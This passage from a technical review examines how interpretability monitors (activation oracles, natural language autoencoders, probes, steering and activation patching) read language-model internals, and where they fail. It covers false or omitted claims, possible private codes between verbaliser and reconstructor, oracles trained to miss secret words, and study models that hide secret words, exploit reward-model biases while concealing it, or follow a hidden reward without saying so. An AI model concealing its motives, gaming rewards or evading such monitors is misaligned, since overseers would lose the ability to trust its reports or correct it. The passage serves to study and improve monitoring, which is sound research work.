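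Using a single activation makes some kinds of inference harder, but it does not replace the controls. Even a rough reconstruction can be enough to answer a question. An ordinary Llama averaged about 0.3 on the benchmark using text reconstructed from a single activation, while Patchscopes averaged about 0.1 with one activation from the same layer. A verbaliser can also still use its own knowledge, since a single activation may be enough to identify a person or topic. Reading fewer activations has a drawback too, as Bauer and colleagues found that oracles' reports contained fewer invented details when the oracles received more activations.

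### When reading the text back is useful

Text inversion is a problem only when a user mistakes it for something else. If a monitor can recover a name from one layer but not from a later one, the difference may help a researcher find where the model discards the name. The monitor could also have missed a name that is still there, so the researcher needs to check the result with a probe or a second monitor. Zhao and colleagues' AVPO system makes errors easier to trace because it reconstructs the text before answering questions. If the reconstruction contains the right name but the answer does not, the mistake came from the answering step.

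An oracle that only recovers the transcript from activations doesn't help a user who already has the transcript and wants to know whether a model is deceiving someone. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks as their oracle but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and do not consider it strong evidence. They argue that if the result held across all tasks, oracles would be no better than a text-reading model for monitoring, but would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains.

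## Checking written reports for false claims and omissions

A report that draws on the activations can still contain false claims, and it can leave out what the user most needs to know. False claims are easier to study because testers can check many of them against the input text. To detect an omission, a tester has to know what the monitor could have reported.

### How many claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 describe activations from ordinary text, such as an article about Korean history. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then picked out the claims that the text could confirm or refute, sorted them by specificity, and judged whether the text supported them.

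| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Specific details were unsupported about three times as often as they were supported. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. The percentages are approximate because Haiku sometimes miscategorized claims.

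The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models seem to do worse. Lek and colleagues found that the original passage contradicted or failed to support 93% of the descriptions' claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Another language model could still use the descriptions alone to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. One passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, but the names it included were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

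Longer training has not reduced false claims. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose, and the quality of the writing declined. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that both unsupported claims and writing faults increased. An index combining the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, but the index and the FVE both rose over the course of training, so the correlation does not show that better reconstruction causes false claims. As unsupported claims increased, the descriptions also became more informative, in that they better distinguished similar passages such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

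All of these figures concern claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these figures do not give an error rate for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the claims an auditor usually cares about.

### Which claims to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the previous nine. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

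Recurrence is weaker evidence than ten independent reports, because the ten activations come from almost the same text and pass through the same verbaliser. A verbaliser that tends to mention some topic will also do so repeatedly, like the NLA that often mentioned "book" for models with other secrets. A tester can check for such tendencies by counting how often comparable claims appear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the unexpected Russian reply and four like it in other languages, counting every mention of a foreign language in the descriptions. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

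Another check is to delete a claim from the description and see whether the reconstructor does worse, as it should if the claim reflects something in the activation. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, though the results for individual transcripts were noisy. But deleting a false claim did more damage if it was related to the text than if it was not. The reconstruction can therefore depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which audited 1,517 claims from the released Qwen NLA, calls such claims grounded but false. The invented names in the Jonn Hart example may work this way, by indicating that a personal name belongs there.

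Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into patterns from a learned dictionary. The two were generally consistent. However, the patterns stand for broad concepts, so they can support a description's theme but seldom a name or quotation in it.

### Tests for hidden codes

The verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code in which words have meanings a human reader would not suspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the information depended on the exact wording or the order of the points, rewriting would destroy it and the FVE would fall sharply.

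Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims and compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences each lowered it substantially. Both of these changes discard information, so a large drop would be likely even if the descriptions contained no code.

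These tests are good evidence against a code based on phrasing, but they could not reveal one based on content. If the pair always used one king's name to stand for another, a paraphrase or a French translation would keep the wrong name, and the reconstructor would still decode it correctly.

### Starting from false descriptions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment that shows how far an NLA can succeed with false content. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and kept the usual training except for the warm start, for which they had Claude write descriptions that were related to each text but false. For a text about a Latin American textile craft, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

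| Warm start | FVE after the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if another model judged it true of the text. The NLA that started with false claims ended up reconstructing almost as well as the ordinary one, but more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. In the ordinary run, training reduced the share of plausible claims by almost two thirds.

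The researchers suggest two explanations. A few accurate words may be enough for a good reconstruction, since Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, since Claude's falsehoods depended on the text. Both could be true, and Anthropic's finding that related falsehoods help reconstruction more than unrelated ones fits the second.

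Training removed text that carried no information about the activation. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared from the verbaliser's output within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor tell them apart. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training puts no pressure on the verbaliser to drop it.

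The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training recipe for it. The Opus 4.6 NLA produces far more true claims, so the percentages probably do not apply to larger models. Still, the experiment shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false even when FVE is high.

### Why a reconstruction score cannot certify a description

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï) proves a more general result. Suppose a verbaliser describes two activations, one from a conversation about trademarks and one from a conversation about copyrights. It writes the right word for each, and the reconstructor turns each word back into the right activation. If the verbaliser instead swaps the two words in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before using them, the reconstructions stay the same but the descriptions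 are wrong.

| Source of the activation | Original description | Swapped description | Reconstruction in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trademark conversation | "trademark" | "copyright" | Trademark activation |
| Copyright conversation | "copyright" | "trademark" | Copyright activation |

The reconstructions are identical, so the FVE is too. But a person who reads the swapped descriptions is wrong both times.

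The same argument works for any reversible relabelling of texts. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, h the activation and σ the relabelling, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The relabelling and its reversal cancel out, so any score that depends only on how well the pair rebuilds activations from its own descriptions must be the same for both versions. A human reader doesn't apply σ⁻¹, so what the reader learns can change completely. Even a perfect FVE therefore can't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean.

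The proof does not show that trained NLAs swap words. The warm start and the penalty for moving away from it favour ordinary English, but the false start shows that this protection depends on what the NLA learns from the warm start. Among the NLAs that developers train in practice, those with a higher FVE might even give more truthful descriptions. Experiments would have to test this.

Developers can also reward truth separately. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps, then for 50 more in which a language model judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could refute. The share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially, but the NLAs became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When the reward applied throughout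 training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The judge could check only claims about the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's thinking.

### Picking the true account from a line-up

Reconstruction cannot answer this question, so Denamganaï measured how much a reader learns from the descriptions. The test used 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as a sentence about what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, it might change a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

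Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acted as the reader. It received either the transcript or the NLA's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation, and chose the account that fitted best. The score is the share of rival accounts that the true account beats, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

A reader can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, because all the rivals are edits of it. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

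gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The table shows the results for Qwen.

| What the reader received | Score | Floor | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLA description | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Transcript | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

The descriptions helped much more on an easier task, in which the wrong accounts came from other conversations. The reader scored 0.857 with the right description and about 0.5 with a mismatched one. The descriptions therefore identify the conversation but barely help to separate a true account of it from a close false one. Gemma's descriptions gave a larger gain of 26%, still far below the transcript's. The gain from the descriptions changed little when the true accounts were reworded to prevent the reader from relying on shared phrasing.

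Private codes are not the main cause. Denamganaï also used the reconstructors as readers, comparing their output for the description with their output for each account. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, did about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

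Some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation. A linear probe trained to recover the general content of the transcript gained only 17%, and only 5% after the rewording. The transcript's result was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only the rivals that another model had rejected after reading the transcript. The test also used one description per conversation, whereas an auditor would normally read many.

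Other monitors did no better. For Gemma, an activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The oracle's only prompt was "Describe this text.", which was not one of its training questions, so it might do better if asked about the disputed claim.

A weak language model can sometimes learn more from descriptions than from the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of essay writers, the period of book extracts and the age of bloggers. It was usually more accurate when it read four to eight NLA descriptions than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. For facts that can be determined from the transcript, an auditor with a capable language model should use the transcript.

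### A hint that the descriptions never mention

Internal monitors matter most for facts that readers cannot determine from the transcript. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The model answered each question with a single letter, once without a hint and once with one. If it chose B without a hint but D after reading that a professor favoured D, the hint had caused the answer. In a matching control case, the professor favoured B and the model kept its original answer. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the suggested letter, so a reader needs the model's answer without the hint to tell them apart.

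The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while most control hints pointed to the right one. A reader who knew the answers could therefore score well without any information about the model. On one set of questions, checking only whether the hint was right gave an AUROC of 0.82. To rule out this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the monitors on just the cases where the hint was wrong.

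On those cases, DeepSeek gained nothing from Qwen's NLA descriptions, and no other way of reading them gained more than 8%. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Yet a linear probe on the same activations could distinguish the two kinds of case. Its AUROC was 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's. On questions that Qwen would have got wrong anyway, where knowing the answers cannot help, the probe reached 0.84 on one set, with a wide range of 0.67 to 0.96 because the sample was small.

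The activations therefore contained information about the hint's effect that the descriptions omitted. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this distinction. Denamganaï also took all the activations from the point just before the answer, because the probe did best there. Descriptions of activations from elsewhere, such as the hint itself, might have mentioned the effect.

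### Why a description leaves something out

Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons for an omission. The activation may not contain the information, training may not reward reporting it, or the NLA may not have learned to report it yet.

Their own hint test may illustrate the first reason. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Over the first 100 training steps, it became easier to tell from the NLA's descriptions whether the square had caused a wrong answer, but further training and changes to the NLA's design brought no more improvement. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under different circumstances. Denamganaï's probes show that activations carry some of this information, at least in a different version of the task.

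Two other tests are consistent with the second reason. In one, Qwen had to answer a maths problem immediately, and the researchers checked whether the description named a plausible method for solving it. In the other, they checked whether the description gave the historical period of a book. Scores on both tests rose early in training and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Information that helps an auditor may do little for reconstruction, so the verbaliser replaces it with information that helps reconstruction more. A developer who keeps the version with the highest FVE could therefore choose one that is worse at the audit.

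By contrast, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of the training, as the third reason would predict. An auditor therefore needs to test an NLA on the kind of information the audit is about, because success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another. For instance, *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* reports that NLA descriptions sometimes give no clue that a model is being evaluated.

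### Oracles that learn not to report a word

Training can also cause an oracle to miss information. The oracle that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on a secret-keeping model named the model's secret word 35% of the time, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original model. When a judge also accepted closely related words, the rates were 51% and 99%.

Probes could still find the secret word inside the oracle, so Bersia and Gaintseva looked for the layers that kept it out of the answer. They undid the changes from training in a few layers at a time. Undoing them in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word the most. Undoing them in the early layers did not help, and undoing them in the last layers had no consistent effect. The middle layers therefore seem to keep the word out of the oracle's answer.

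In another test, one model hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a model that hid only "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on a model that hid only "moon" did the reverse. Both oracles read the same activations, so the low probability each gave to one of the words came from its training.

A likely explanation is that every activation in the oracle's training data carried a trace of the same word, and the trace never helped answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this directly. If this is right, adapting an oracle to a suspect model could make it miss whatever is always present in that model, including the secret the auditor is looking for.

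The oracle's confidence would not necessarily reveal a miss, since it was often confident in a different word. An auditor has to consider how often the oracle misses the hidden word. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model hides "leaf", and that the oracle never names the word when it is absent. If the oracle finds hidden words 94% of the time and does not name "leaf", the probability that the model hides it falls to about 6%. If the oracle finds them only 35% of the time, the probability falls only to 39%.

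### Layers and positions

A description's contents also depend on which layer the NLA reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit most of these biases and to hide this.

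An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the invented study. NLAs trained on the researchers' usual layer, two thirds of the way through, often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor who used only the later layer would have found odd preferences but missed their shared motive.

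Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect without retraining. Their standard NLA was trained on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it revealed six secret words more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a version that takes activations from 28 layers at once. It revealed these words more reliably than the standard version and did about as well or better on the other tests.

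The best token position to check also varies. Descriptions mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. In another test, a broken tool led Qwen to invent a result, and descriptions were about equally likely to reveal the invention at any point in the false passage. Checking a few random tokens could easily miss the secret word but would probably cover part of a long false passage.

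### Reading a report in practice

One case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the position of a claim matters. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions of the token where it gave this answer referred to deception, which could suggest that the model had planned to mislead the user.

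Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read more of the transcript and found no reference to deception before that token. They concluded that Opus had noticed the conflict as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. They then traced which internal features had contributed to the answer and found that Opus had already computed 491 while reading the question. Its answer depended more on that result than on the tool's.

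The evidence supports five rules for reading such reports:

- Check claims about the input against the transcript. If they are correct, do not assume that claims about the model's thinking are correct too.
- Give more weight to themes than to names, numbers and quotations. Trust a specific claim more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens but rarely appears in descriptions of unrelated text.
- Note where a claim first appears. A plan should show up before the action, whereas a reaction may appear only with it.
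- Do not treat silence as evidence of absence until the monitor has found the same kind of state in known cases, at the same layer and in similar positions.
- Confirm any claim that would affect a decision with a method that does not use the verbaliser, such as a probe or a change to the prompt. When descriptions suggested that Opus took a user to be Russian, for instance, the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". The model still replied in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not the cause.

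## Testing whether the reported state affects what the model does

A monitor can correctly report information that the model does not use. Suppose a probe detects almost perfectly when a model is about to lie. It may be detecting the state that leads to the lie, or only a by-product, such as the tone the model is about to adopt. The by-product is a useful warning sign as long as it accompanies lying, but a change in the prompt or in the model's training could remove it without stopping the lying.

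To test whether the reported state affects behaviour, researchers change that state, keep the input and the rest of the model the same, and check whether the behaviour changes as the report implies. They also need a control, usually a random change of the same size, because almost any large enough change to an activation can alter the output.

### Removing information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property in BERT's activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% of the time before any deletion.

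| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Type of name (person, place) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but BERT's predictions did not depend on those boundaries at this stage. The predictions depended heavily on part of speech. The result for grammatical role is harder to interpret, because deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage as deleting grammatical role. When the researchers gave BERT the deleted labels back and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered to 93% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so deleting grammatical role must have removed other information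 too.

Deleting only the direction that a probe uses is a common but poor test of whether a model uses the reported state, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. If an activation holds the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). Both a new probe and the model can still read y from the second copy. In small models trained to track brackets or other running totals, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

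The shortcut can therefore make a state that the model relies on appear unused. For one pretrained model, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while deleting every direction that a linear probe could use removed almost all of the accuracy. If a refitted probe can still recover the information after a deletion, a small effect doesn't suggest that the model can do without it. Even if the refitted probe fails, the model might use a nonlinear copy. Jiang also found that deletion had the largest effect several layers before the layer where probes were most accurate, so the layer where a probe works best can be the wrong one for this test.

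Deletion can also show which parts of a probe's signal matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Gemma-2-9B into patterns. It ranked the patterns by how closely they matched the weights of the truth probe described earlier, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top patterns were on both lists. Deleting these shared patterns changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for patterns that ranked highly only by their match to the probe and 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the patterns on one half of the data and tested them on the other. These changes did not restore honesty. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not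 that was correct.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. If the state that the direction encodes affects what the model does, steering should produce the corresponding behaviour.

Several deception probes have failed this test. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on one family of models and used them to detect instructed lies in other families, with an average AUROC of 0.933. But adding the deception direction to honest runs never produced a coherent lie, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the truth, in eight attempts each. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), steering along a probe's direction changed a model's rate of disclosing a hidden fact by 2 to 9 percentage points, an effect no clearer than that of random directions. The experiment used only 27 scenarios, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

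Other attempts have worked, though not in every model. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), steering an AI agent away from a signal that precedes deception made it honest more often. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were almost perfect in two models, but intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in one and no reliable effect in the other. A probe's accuracy therefore does not guarantee that intervening along its direction will change what the model does.

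### Swapping activations between runs

Steering requires the engineer to choose how strongly to change an activation. Swapping, usually called activation patching, instead replaces the activation with one the model produced on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which an engineer saves an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation carries information that the model uses to recall where a landmark is.

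To test one direction v, with length 1, the engineer swaps only the component along it:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Here h_A is the saved activation and h_B the one it partly replaces.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used such swaps to test probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. The model completed prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Swapping in the component from someone born in the 1980s should have moved the predicted decade towards the 1980s. The researchers measured the average squared error, in decades, between the prediction after the swap and the birth decade of the person the component came from.

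| Direction | Error after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| No swap | 13.7 |
| Ordinary probe | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to change the output | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe fitted the birth years best but had no effect on the output. The cause lies in how regression sets its weights. For directions that vary independently of one another, each weight is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

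where c is the direction's covariance with the birth year, s² its variance, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose a direction barely varies (s² = 0.0001) and has a covariance of 0.001 by chance. Without a penalty, its weight is 10. A direction that the model really uses, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, gets only 0.25. With the penalty that worked best in this experiment, λ/n is 1.25 and the weights become 0.0008 and 0.19.

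The ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, so testing it on them would have revealed a problem. But in a toy transformer, an ordinary probe stayed about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on new data and still had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of an intervention. Their evidence covers one large model and probes for numerical quantities, whereas most safety probes are classifiers. Even the best direction left about half of the original error.

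A successful swap can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues describe a direction that combines two unrelated parts: one that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and one that could change the output but is the same for both prompts. For example, let h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and suppose that only the second number affects the answer. Replacing h_B's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 with h_A's gives (0, 1). The second number was 0 in both runs and is now 1, so the answer changes. Replacing all of h_B with h_A would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

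*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes the whole-activation swap as a reference for this reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the desired output. On one published benchmark, the method typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. When they trained the directions to match the effect of switching the whole input, instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. An effect larger than that of the whole-activation swap is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a state especially well.

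### Attribution graphs and the wrong tool result

The methods above test one state at a time. An attribution graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to other features and to the output, so it can suggest the whole sequence of steps from question to answer. Šekrst and Geld discuss an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature and inserted a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento".

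The graph came from a substitute model trained to imitate the original in more readable parts, so it could be right about the substitute but wrong about the original. The intervention is stronger evidence than the graph alone because it changed the original model's answer to "Sacramento", although the features still came from the substitute.

When the rigged tool returned 492, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace that answer to the model's own earlier calculation. The NLA's descriptions had already suggested this, so the graph independently supports what they implied about the answer's origin. It does not test their references to deception, because it compared features for "ends in 91" and "ends in 92", which do not concern what Opus meant the user to believe.

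### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor in an NLA turns text into activations, so researchers can also change a description and test what the change does to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". In the description of the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor produced one activation from the original description and one from the edited version. They then added the difference between the two, Δ, to the model's activation at the line break:

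h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α is the length of the push relative to the activation. From α = 0.5 upwards, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines became incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit contained the new rhyme words, so the push might have made those words more likely without changing a plan.

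In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the token that closes the formula and averaged the resulting vector differences. Adding this average at that token produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not name any number to output, so it could not have caused the switch by making a particular word more likely.

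Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that came before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the push carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. On that reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Odd numbers were also the default, so a push that disrupted the information about the reward might have restored them. Comparison with a random vector may not rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to disrupt that information specifically. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through the public version of Opus.

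Vitenko (*VERS*, 2026) independently tested edited descriptions using an NLA for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The descriptions came from paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning about maths. Vitenko replaced the last part of each description, which predicts what comes next, with a sentence predicting either doubt or the next step of the solution. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after one push at a strength of 0.25.

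| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting the next step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits had the expected effect where there was room for change. But Vitenko did not test whether the NLA's description was necessary, and a generic sentence about continuing the solution might have had the same effect. The unedited part of one description quoted a sentence the model had never written. A successful edit therefore supports at most the claim that the researcher edited, and the rest of the description may still be false.

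### Strong pushes, side effects and failures

Vitenko kept the push small because at larger strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) shows that a strong push can mislead. In one test, the researchers subtracted a deception direction to stop a model from leaving out information. At a strength of 0.5, a judge's deception score fell from 49.7 to 37.4. At 1.5, it rose to 75.4, and the coherence score fell from 100 to 56. Testing only the higher strength would have suggested that the direction worked in reverse.

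Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common intervention methods, including some that swap natural values, produce activations that don't arise in normal use. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways the model does not normally use. They note that some experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15. A tester should therefore report results at several strengths and check that the output remains coherent.

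An intervention may also change several properties at once. The rabbit edit changed the animal, its food and the rhyme words, so the result cannot show which mattered. Separate edits, each with its own predicted effect, would be more informative.

A failed intervention is weak evidence that a state does not affect what the model does. The model may hold another copy of the information, as in Jiang's example, or may already have used it at an earlier layer. The choice of layer can matter a lot, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they replaced the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the "mouse" description. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

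## When the model or the person reports on itself

Asking a system about its own states doesn't require access to its activations or a separate monitor. Psychologists have studied people's self-reports for decades and found that their accuracy depends heavily on what the question is about.

### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone rejected the idea when the researchers suggested it.

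People also misjudged what had helped them solve a problem. In one puzzle, they had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Seeing a cord swing helped them and seeing a weight twirl on a cord did not, but they said the opposite.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, without observing the process that produced it. Such an explanation is right whenever the plausible cause is the real one, so a correct report does not prove that the person observed the process. A better test compares the person's report with an outsider's. In one study, people judged a job applicant and then reported what had influenced their judgements. Outsiders who only read about the situation gave much the same account. The text-only control for activation oracles is based on the same comparison.

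The stocking result is limited evidence against introspection. Position affected choices on average, but some shoppers would have picked the same pair wherever it lay, and they were right to deny that its position mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the case misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can know which pair she prefers without knowing what caused the preference.

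In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people can be wrong even about which option they chose. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. For 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials, and on about a quarter by the most generous count. On the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

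### What people report well

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics, arguing that a report is accurate if the person attended to the information and still has it in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 can report the intermediate results. But a person asked to explain an earlier choice of stockings may never have attended to the cause, and so has to infer it. They therefore recommended asking people what they are thinking, during a task or immediately afterwards, rather than why they did something.

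Confidence can also indicate accuracy. The person in Dayan's example was right far more often when highly confident. Peters and Azimi Asrari add that people whose confidence matches their accuracy more closely tend to learn faster. But Peters and Azimi Asrari also cite evidence that people misjudge their peripheral vision because they have the wrong expectations about how noisy it is, as Fleming and Daw's model would predict.

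| What people report | Usual accuracy | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thoughts they are attending to | Good during the task or just after it | Thinking aloud |
| Whether a simple decision was right | Well above chance, but often over- or underconfident | Confidence ratings |
| Which option they just chose | Easy to mislead | Choice blindness |
| What caused a choice | Poor unless the cause is an obvious one | Stockings, cords |

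### Planting a known state in a language model

Researchers can ask a language model similar questions, and can also plant a state in its activations so they know the right answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

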